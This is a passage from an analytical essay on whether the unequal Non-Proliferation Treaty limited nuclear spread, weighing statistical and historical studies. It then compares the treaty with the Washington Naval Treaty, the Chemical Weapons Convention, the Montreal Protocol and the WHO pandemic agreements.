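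Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and again in 2022. Its diplomats have claimed that it promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the text also mentions borders and the use of force. The United States and Britain arguably kept their own promises, which were limited. The memorandum provided for Ukraine to get help through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

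### Assurances and umbrellas

Most other states have been promised less than Ukraine. In 1995, shortly before the parties made the NPT permanent, all five nuclear-weapon states declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members. China's declaration was unconditional, but the other four made an exception for a state that joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies. Since 2010 the United States has also limited its promise to states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, and it decides which states comply. These are political declarations, which a government can change.

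Even a binding promise of this kind would not have protected Iran or Ukraine, because their attackers used conventional weapons. A state that fears invasion needs an ally willing to fight for it. A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend a country, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States extends one to the other members of NATO and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. Russia extends one to Belarus and a few other allies.

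Roughly 150 parties to the NPT have no nuclear umbrella, including almost all of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Many do not want one. For a country like Uruguay, which has no nuclear-armed enemy, an alliance would bring obligations and perhaps make it a target. The lack of an umbrella matters more to states such as Ukraine, or the Arab countries within reach of Israel and Iran. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, and the two governments have been vague about whether it covers nuclear weapons.

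Nuclear umbrellas reduce the number of states that want their own bombs, but they give the best protection to countries that were already rich or strategically useful. Even these countries now doubt America's promise to defend them. By June 2026 ten NATO members, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, had joined or expressed interest in talks with France about its new policy, under which France could temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries. The United States had meanwhile discussed basing its own nuclear weapons in more NATO states.

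## Whether the unequal treaty kept the number of nuclear states down

Years before the NPT existed, governments worried that frightened allies would build their own bombs. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told a news conference that he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, quotes him and notes that only five more countries have them today. People who think the treaty succeeded usually start from that comparison, but those who think nobody contained the bomb can answer that the number of nuclear-armed states has never been higher (Our World in Data, 2025).

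Both statements are true, but neither is much evidence about the treaty's effect. Kennedy wanted a test ban, which gave him a reason to sound alarmed. Forecasters also tended to count every state that could build a bomb, including many that did not want one. After India's test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten other nations had the potential and the incentives to follow, according to the American history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. The CIA knew about the NPT when it made that forecast and was still too pessimistic, so a missed forecast is weak evidence that a treaty worked.

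The rate of spread is a little more informative. Six states built the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty entered into force in 1970, or about one every four years. Only four have done so in the 56 years since, compared with about 13 at the earlier pace. But the early builders included all the main victors of the Second World War, which had the strongest motives and the best laboratories, so the pace would probably have slowed after them under any rules.

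### How many states tried and how many stopped

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of the paper gives sixteen launches, which suggests that these counts are imprecise. About two thirds of the states that explored building the bomb never acquired it.

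The table combines the dates of the ten successful programmes with the best-known cases of states that stopped short. It counts a state as armed from its first device. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which builds on Bleek's work, counts a state as armed only once it can deliver the weapon. That stricter test would move India from the 1970s to the 1980s.

| Decade | Began a programme that succeeded | First device | Main programmes that ended without a bomb | Armed states at the end |
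|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | United States, Soviet Union | Germany, Japan | 2 |
| 1950s | France, China, Israel | Britain | None | 3 |
| 1960s | India | France, China, Israel | Sweden | 6 |
| 1970s | Pakistan, South Africa | India, South Africa | South Korea, Taiwan | 8 |
| 1980s | North Korea | Pakistan | Taiwan (again), Yugoslavia | 9 |
| 1990s | None | None | Argentina, Brazil, Iraq | 8 |
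| 2000s | None | North Korea | Libya, Syria, Iran's work on warheads | 9 |
| 2010–2026 | None known | None | None known | 9 |

The number of armed states has moved between eight and nine for about forty years. No state that started after the 1980s is known to have finished a bomb. Something clearly changed, but the table cannot show what it was.

Müller credits the treaty with much of the change. He counts 26 states that gave up some kind of nuclear weapons activity, a broad category ranging from Norway's early interest to South Africa's finished bombs. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, then examined why states stop. Lack of money was not generally the reason. Müller estimates that around a hundred states could start a programme today, judging by what North Korea could afford when it began in the late 1960s.

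His best evidence is timing. Only Canada, Norway and Indonesia gave up their nuclear ambitions before the NPT talks, and most of the others stopped during the talks or afterwards. By his count, only Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Nigeria developed their ambitions after the treaty. That count is too favourable to the treaty because it leaves out Pakistan, which began in 1972. The timing of the exits is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a programme has to exist for a while before a country can end it.

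Many of the states that renounced the bomb were also becoming democracies, including Spain, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. Müller thinks democratisation and the treaty worked together, because new governments wanted international respect and the treaty had made renouncing the bomb a recognised way to earn it. He points out that democracy was not enough on its own, since the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were all democracies when they chose the bomb. His explanation seems plausible, but it is an interpretation of two dozen histories and not a test.

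### Members and non-members compared

Researchers have looked for the treaty's effect statistically, by comparing many countries over many years. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, two American political scientists, listed 13 earlier studies of this kind. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

All such studies face the problem that governments choose whether to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 states want a bomb and that the treaty has no effect. If 80 of the 90 uninterested states join, along with 2 of the 10 interested ones, then 2 of the 82 members are working on a bomb, or 2.4 per cent, compared with 8 of the 18 non-members, or 44 per cent. The treaty would look very effective, but only because most of the states that wanted a bomb had stayed out and most of the others had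 joined.

Sceptics such as Richard Betts think this is roughly what happened, and that the treaty is more a result of restraint than a cause of it. Other nuclear treaties show some evidence of sorting. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which might have reasons or means to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

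Sorting cannot fully explain the NPT's record, because some members did want the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes governments that joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get technology, and then found that inspections made it harder to pursue a bomb. In other countries, new leaders regretted a predecessor's decision to sign but could not leave the treaty without revealing their plans. Researchers have difficulty identifying these governments because they have every reason to pretend they never wanted a bomb.

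In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get round this by matching. For each country-year (one country in one year), they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT, given what was known about it. They then paired members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood, and compared how often each group pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

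In a given year, the estimated probability that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, about a sixth as high. If these rates applied to all of 180 members, about two would be pursuing a bomb in an average year, compared with twelve if they were outside the treaty. This calculation is crude, because members such as Luxembourg and Fiji differ greatly from the states that drive the estimate. Still, two is roughly consistent with the handful of members known to have been cheating in the 1980s and 1990s.

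The reliability of the result depends mostly on what the model left out. If some governments stayed out of the treaty because they secretly wanted the bomb, matching on observable facts would not account for that. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the direction of their finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be large. A smaller one could still explain part of the gap, so the true effect may be well below the estimate.

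There are also few cases, so reclassifying one or two states can change a study's results. The dates of secret programmes are uncertain, and historians still argue over whether Argentina had one.

Comparing members with non-members has two other, less obvious limits. Nearly all the useful comparisons must come from the treaty's first few decades, because almost every state has been a member since then. The treaty may also have held back states outside it, since the export rules it encouraged hindered Pakistan and India too. The comparison misses any effect that both groups share, which would make the estimate of the treaty's effect too low.

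CSIS concludes that the study is the most credible statistical answer so far, but that the question may still be "fundamentally unidentified", a phrase borrowed from two econometricians. Both judgments seem right, since we can't observe a world without the treaty to compare with ours.

More recent work has moved away from looking for a single effect. In *Research*, a summary of his own studies, Kaplow describes a 2024 article in which he built statistical models on one period and tested how well they predicted nuclear programmes in others. He found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time, so the treaty's average effect over the whole nuclear age may be a poor guide to its effect now. Kaplow (2015) argued that even treaties that only sort states can be useful when there are several of them, because a country's neighbours can learn something about its intentions from which ones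 it joins.

The inspectors' record is the best reason to believe that the treaty did more than separate states that wanted the bomb from those that didn't. No state has built a bomb while it was under the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty first, and faced some consequences for leaving. Iraq came close in 1991, perhaps within a year of a test, and Syria hid its reactor until Israel bombed it. But inspectors caught North Korea's false accounts and documented much of Iran's secret work, which gave other governments evidence to act on. CSIS also mentions that a treaty can give people inside a country a reason to want compliance, such as power station operators who depend on foreign fuel.

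### Allies, sanctions and sellers

Inspectors can only report, so the outcome also depended on what powerful governments did. Countries like Germany and Japan are usually thought to have held back because the United States protected them. A 2014 study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, which Gartzke and Kroenig summarise, supports the idea that security guarantees reduce an ally's incentive to build its own weapons.

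Müller raises two objections. Sixteen of the states that gave up their nuclear ambitions were non-aligned or newly independent and had no alliance to rely on. Most of the European allies gave up theirs in the 1960s, just when a change in NATO strategy was making the American promise look less certain. Under the old strategy, the United States had threatened massive nuclear retaliation for any Soviet attack. The new one called for a more gradual response, which left Europeans wondering whether the United States would ever use its nuclear weapons to defend them.

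A protector can also threaten to withdraw its protection if an ally seeks the bomb, and an ally that depends on its protector's troops cannot easily ignore this. Gene Gerzhoy, an American political scientist, argued in 2015 that the United States stopped West Germany partly by making such a threat. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is more doubtful about coercion. He argues that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to stop one that has begun, and he gives more weight to American troops stationed in the ally's country and to the ally's economic dependence. South Korea fits both accounts fairly well. American pressure made it cancel the purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976, and its interest in a bomb revived after President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops.

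Sanctions are harder to judge, because they work best when nobody has to use them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American laws of the 1970s, which threatened to cut off aid to states seeking the bomb, deterred the governments with the most to lose, which either never started or quietly stopped. The governments that went ahead and were sanctioned, like North Korea's, cared least about the penalties, so sanctions that are actually imposed nearly always seem to fail. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's book, Fuhrmann praises it for showing where to look for the effect of sanctions, and notes its implication that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy. The logic is sound, but the claim is difficult to disprove because a government that never started leaves few documents explaining why.

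In a fourth account, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on competition between suppliers of nuclear technology. If several countries are eager to sell, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better terms, including fewer controls. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union closed off this route to the bomb.

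The causes were too entangled to say what share of the credit each deserves. When Washington put pressure on West Germany or South Korea, it often asked them to sign the NPT. Inspectors helped to supply the evidence that sanctions needed. The treaty would probably have held back few determined governments without American power behind it. If there had been no treaty, the United States would have had to persuade each government separately, with no agreed rule to point to and no way to assure it that its neighbours had promised the same.

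### Why two rivals worked together

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two popular views of the NPT in a formal model. One is that the treaty was a bargain which most states accepted because it suited them. The other is that it was a cartel in which the states that had the bomb kept others out. Coe and Vaynman argue that each view is half right, and that neither the bargain nor the cartel would have worked alone.

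Most states would rather go without the bomb if their rivals do too. They comply willingly, but only as long as they expect someone to stop the few states that want the bomb regardless. Stopping a state can mean cutting aid, threatening to end an alliance or using force, and the superpowers can't do this to many states at once. Enforcement is therefore practical only because most states comply willingly.

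An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can break down. Say that each superpower would put in up to 10 units of effort to prevent any further spread, and that stopping one determined state takes 4. If the two share the effort equally, each puts in 2 per state and is willing to stop up to five. A superpower acting alone has to put in all 4, so it will stop at most two. If there are four determined states, the superpowers will stop them all together, with each putting in 8. If they quarrel and each has to act alone, stopping all four would take 16, more than either is willing to put in. Once some of the four get the bomb, their neighbours have a new reason to want one, and the number of states to be stopped goes up.

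The superpowers had a reason to collude besides cost. If the United States had restrained West Germany while the Soviet Union armed its own allies, it would have used its own resources to make itself weaker, so each needed to see the other restrain its allies. According to Thomas Maddux's introduction to *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of scholars' reviews, Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' change of mind to the early spread's effects on both alliances. France became harder for Washington to manage, and China broke with Moscow.

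In this account the superpowers gain the most, since they keep their weapons and much of their influence over their allies. States with dangerous neighbours also gain, provided that the enforcers stop those neighbours. The losers are the states that wanted the bomb but depended too heavily on a superpower to refuse. A state can also lose from selective enforcement, as Egypt did when the United States stopped pressing Israel. The model requires only that most states prefer the terms to a world in which everybody arms, whether or not the terms are fair.

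Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join or comply. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially. One of the reviewers, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks they overrate non-proliferation as a motive. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, and to the rough nuclear equality that made both sides want to settle matters in Europe. He argues that when other Cold War aims conflicted with stopping the bomb, the other aims took priority. American policy towards Pakistan in the 1980s is good evidence for this view.

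CSIS adds that collusion cannot explain the years after 1991. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty in the 1990s, and the parties made it permanent, even though there were no longer two superpowers to make them do so. A defender of the model could reply that enforcement had become easier, because the United States had no equal and Russia mostly cooperated. That is reasonable, but it extends a theory about two rivals to a world with one dominant power.

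The present is a more direct test because the great powers have fallen out. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American policy has helped keep the spread slow since 1945 but is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that growing rivalry is eroding the system that superpower cooperation supported. The United States may also lose interest in enforcement. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* reports that letting allies get their own bombs was a marginal idea in 2016 but that American defence experts discussed it openly in 2026.

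The collapse has not happened so far. Russia and China have protected North Korea and Iran from new UN penalties for several years, and no new state has acquired the bomb. Great-power agreement may matter less than it does in the model. It may also be too early to tell, because most programmes since the 1950s took about ten years.

### Does unfairness change what states do?

If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state can resent the terms and still have good reasons to keep to them. Many diplomats and scholars think the resentment will eventually matter anyway. Scheinman (2021) describes the dispute over "linkage", the idea that progress on disarmament affects whether other states seek weapons or accept tighter rules. Supporters of arms control are generally confident that linkage exists, and others are less sure.

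Linkage is very difficult to test. All non-nuclear-weapon states are subject to the same unequal treaty, so researchers cannot compare states with fair terms to states with unfair ones. They can compare periods, but the periods differ in too many other ways. The largest cuts in arsenals came in the 1990s, when Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine also gave up their programmes or weapons. Linkage would explain this timing, but the end of the Cold War and the spread of democracy would explain it equally well.

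In one of the clearer predictions, Müller wrote in 2008 that if the five recognised nuclear states kept refusing to disarm, and the crises over North Korea and Iran ended badly, nobody could hold back countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Egypt and Nigeria for ever. He expected slow but steady erosion. Most of what he feared about the five and the two crises has since happened, yet none of these countries is known to have started a weapons programme. He set no deadline, so the prediction has not failed, but eighteen years without a case should lower confidence in it.

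Many governments voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons because they were dissatisfied with the five recognized nuclear states, but none of those governments has left the NPT. A UN vote has few consequences for the government that casts it, so it is better evidence of resentment than of what the government will do.

Refusing the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger form of inspection, is a more serious step. Brazil and Egypt both link their refusals to the inequality of the nuclear order, but each has other motives or a particular neighbour in mind. If resentment were a strong cause of refusal in general, it should show up among the states that complain the most. Yet Austria, Indonesia, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria and South Africa are among the most prominent parties to the ban treaty, and all eight have accepted the protocol. Roughly forty states also brought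 it into force after 2010, when disarmament was going badly. This evidence counts against a general effect, though eight countries are a small sample and some states might have accepted sooner under fairer terms.

Surveys are even less useful. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of the public favour a national bomb, but South Koreans live next to North Korea and have doubts about American protection. Pollsters seldom ask people in non-nuclear states whether the treaty's unfairness would change their minds, and there is very little systematic evidence on what officials think in private. Most of what scholars know about elite resentment comes from interviews and speeches, including the diplomats' statements that Tannenwald relied on. Her claim that unfairness makes states resist new duties is plausible, but the claim that it makes them want the bomb has much weaker support.

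Having to keep a promise that others are breaking is a different kind of unfairness, and it does seem to matter. Using data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more recent violations of the regime. He argues that each state complies only as long as the others do, and watches the record to see whether they are complying. In *Membership*, a related study of why states join, Kaplow (2022) found that the regime's perceived effectiveness explains the pattern better than American pressure does. Strong verification and enforcement made states more willing to sign, because they could expect others to keep their word.

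The finding about violations could partly reflect fear, since a neighbour's secret programme is a threat as well as an injustice. Whether states are reacting to the threat or the injustice may not matter much for policy, because either way unarmed states seem to react more to cheating by other unarmed states than to slow disarmament by the five. If so, Iran's unexplained uranium endangers the treaty more than the loss of New START does, even if the five have done more to break the spirit of the bargain.

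Compensating states that lack nuclear weapons can increase the risk that they seek them. Kaplow and Robert Brown examined IAEA technical aid given since 1972, one of the main benefits that poorer members receive. States that got help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and handling reactor fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. Some may have asked for the help because they were already interested in weapons, so the aid need not have been the cause. But civil and military work overlap in the fuel cycle, so rewarding states' restraint with this kind of help gives them more of what they would need to build weapons.

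## Treaties that gave weaker states other terms

Governments have offered weaker states rewards other than nuclear technology, and rules different from the NPT's, in agreements on battleships, poison gas, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and viruses.

| Agreement | Rule | Who decides | What the weaker side received | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan | The five signatories, by agreement | Limits on the stronger fleets and on their bases near Japan | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
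| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | No member may have chemical weapons | A council of 41 members without vetoes | Disarmament by the largest holders | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used gas after joining |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every member gives up the same chemicals, developing countries later | Rich and developing countries, with a majority of each | Extra time and money | Members ended nearly all use of the main chemicals |
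| Influenza framework, 2011, and Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Countries share viruses and get a share of the vaccines | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), mostly by consensus | A claim on vaccines and medicines | No pandemic has tested the first, and the second is unfinished |

### Five battleships to three

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished and unfinished, if the other naval powers made similar cuts. The resulting treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States,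 *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). So the strongest navies had to accept limits too, which the NPT never required of the nuclear powers. The treaty had no inspectors and only required governments to report the size and building dates of new ships, but rivals could check much of this themselves because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907, as the historian Sadao Asada explains in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be about 43 per cent stronger than Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent of its strength, and about 67 per cent stronger if Japan had 60 per cent. Japanese intelligence reported that American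 planners also thought they needed to be 50 per cent stronger, so no ratio could have satisfied both navies.

Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent anyway. He had admitted to parliament in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States in a naval race, and an unlimited race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60 per cent. In return, he got a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. An American fleet would then have to fight far from any large base. If it lost 15 per cent of its strength as a result (an invented figure), the ratio would shift from 10 to 6 to 8.5 to 6, and Japan would have about 71 per cent of American strength.

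The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation, opposed the deal. He believed that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so 70 per cent was already a concession, and that the United States was dictating an "unequal treaty". Japanese people used that phrase for the treaties that Western powers had forced on their country in the 1850s. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, he shouted that, as far as he was concerned, war with America began that day.

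The minister died in 1923, and Kanji's faction gradually gained control of the navy. Another conference, in London in 1930, gave Japan 69.75 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, according to the historian Roger Dingman in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the treaty through over the navy's opposition. A nationalist shot him a few weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound.

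In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hirosi Saito said that Japan wanted to end the "ratio system" and negotiate a new agreement that was "just, fair and adequate". The American secretary of state replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934) that the United States supported equal security, but that countries with different defensive needs should not all have equal armaments. Hull was defending an unequal treaty with the same principle that Jaswant Singh later used to attack one. Hull had a point, because Britain and the United States had to guard more than one ocean, so equal fleets would have made Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. Japan could reply that the United States had no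 right to decide how much security Japan needed.

The unequal ratio is only part of the reason Japan left. Saito wrote that Japan had wanted all the parties to give notice together, but none agreed. France and Italy did not join Japan, though their ratio was much worse, at only a third of the British tonnage. The Japanese navy had also spent more than two decades asking for 70 per cent, which was still an unequal ratio. It objected mainly to the size of the gap. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy, and that the navy got its way because of long-standing faults in civilian control. Dingman adds that governments had come to see military spending as a way out of the Depression. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had also made a conflict with the United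 States more likely.

The insult of the ratio probably helped Kanji win followers and made compromise dangerous for politicians, but it seems unlikely to have ended the treaty without Japan's ambitions in China. A 70 per cent ratio in 1922 might have kept the moderates in charge of the navy for longer, but it would not have stopped the army from invading Manchuria. When Japan left the treaty, it also lost its main protection against American industry, which could then build as many battleships as Congress would pay for.

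### One rule for every army

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires all members alike to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. When it entered into force in 1997, Russia and the United States, the two countries best placed to demand an exception, held most of the world's stocks. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Together they had more than nine tenths of the 72,304 tonnes that members eventually declared and destroyed.

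Russia and the United States were slow to destroy their chemical weapons. The convention gave members ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more. India and South Korea finished by 2009, but Russia took until 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) then confirmed that no declared stocks remained. Members did not punish either country for the delay, but they also gave Libya and Iraq extra time, so powerful states were not the only ones to benefit.

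Weaker states have a better position under the Chemical Weapons Convention than in the nuclear system. The OPCW, which implements the convention, inspects civil chemical plants in all member countries with relevant industries, including the United States and China. Its 41-member council takes important decisions by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No government has ever used this right. An American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, so members are not fully equal in practice.

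The same rule can also affect states very unequally. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia gave up old gas shells but kept thousands of nuclear weapons. An Arab state without nuclear weapons that gave up gas would lose its cheapest deterrent against Israel. Arab governments began trying to link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament in the late 1980s, and Egypt still refuses to join the convention as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it. North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

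Syria committed the worst known violations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it did not declare everything. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that the government used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and an OPCW team later found that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Majority voting allowed the OPCW to publish findings about who was responsible, but it could not stop the attacks, and any serious penalty still needed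 the Security Council's approval.

In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The word "declared" therefore matters in any account of the destruction, because an inspector can watch a state burn the stock it admits to but may never find a few kilograms in a laboratory.

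### More time and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, while poorer ones were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The protocol therefore gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year an extra ten years to meet each limit.

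Extra time did not satisfy China and India, which stayed out of the treaty at first. With about two billion people between them, they could have used 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year without exceeding 0.3 kilograms per person. That was more than half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the world used in 1986. At a meeting in London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, through a new Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

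Those two could do enough harm to demand something in return, as a state close to a bomb can. But the fund also pays countries that never had that power. In July 2026 it approved $111 million for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The parties refill the fund every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount so far according to the IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. They were due to agree on funding for the next three years in November 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

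The London meeting also changed how the parties vote. Under the 1987 text, the parties could tighten the limits only by a two-thirds vote that included countries responsible for at least half of total consumption, which gave most of the power to rich countries. Now they need the support of two thirds of all parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A tighter limit on a chemical already covered binds every party, including those that voted against it.

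The fund's executive committee has seven members from each group and uses the same double-majority rule. A decision needs ten of the 14 votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of one group can block it. In the full meeting of the parties, the rule protects the donors. Without it, developing countries, which are about three quarters of the 198 parties, could reach two thirds on their own and vote themselves any amount of money. Both groups have nearly always preferred consensus, but they negotiate knowing that neither can outvote the other.

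The protocol has worked well. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for almost all uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and the parties have ended about 99 per cent of their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. In its 2022 assessment, the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

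Besides offering money, the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have had trouble buying them. By the late 1980s the American company DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes, and it supported international controls. The protocol's fund made a fair transition affordable, but only because engineers had found substitutes for the chemicals used in refrigerators.

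### Viruses for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO. It had recorded more human deaths from the disease than any other country. The WHO's laboratories passed samples on to vaccine makers, and an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. In a pandemic, Indonesia probably could not have bought enough of the vaccine. Health minister Siti Fadilah Supari argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory, as it owns its plants and animals under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

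Supari had found a real injustice, but her response was dangerous because scientists need fresh samples to notice when a virus is starting to spread more easily between people. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from a late warning. Her fear about vaccines proved reasonable two years later, when a different flu caused a pandemic and rich countries bought most of the early doses.

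In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework for flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Countries share samples quickly, and companies that want them sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it produces. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratories also contribute a total of $28 million a year, half of the laboratories' estimated running costs. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding. It did not apply to COVID-19, which is not a flu. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so no one knows whether companies and their governments would let the promised doses leave the country.

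WHO members tried to extend the idea after COVID-19. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). In a pandemic, participating companies would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it as a donation. That would be a large improvement on 2021, but still a small share, since low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people.

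The agreement leaves its most important details to an annex on access to viruses and the sharing of benefits, and governments cannot sign it until they adopt the annex. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes that the United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, took no part in the final talks. WHO members missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and extended it by a year.

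Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals. African governments want the country that finds a virus to keep control of the samples and raw data, and users to accept binding duties early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both sides accept contracts in principle, but the EU and other industrialised countries warn that full duties from the first stage of research would slow down science, burden small companies and tempt users to get viruses elsewhere. Developing countries have reason to want the contracts in writing first, since a promise to negotiate benefits later would leave them in the same position as the states without the bomb after 1968.

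Love (2026), an American campaigner for cheaper medicines, doubts in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that either model gives poor countries much power. A company can often get a virus from another source, he points out, so one country's threat to withhold it is weak. He proposes that governments enforce the sharing of benefits when companies apply to sell their products, because companies cannot avoid that step. Enforcement would be easier at that point and would not hold up research. However, it would depend on the governments with the largest drug markets, which kept most of the early vaccines for themselves, whereas poor countries can withhold samples without those governments' permission.

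The talks were still unfinished at the end of 2026. After two weeks of negotiations in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) ("WHO reports progress in negotiations on pandemic agreement"). Governments now aim to adopt the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty of them would then have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

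### Could such terms hold for a weapon that decides wars?

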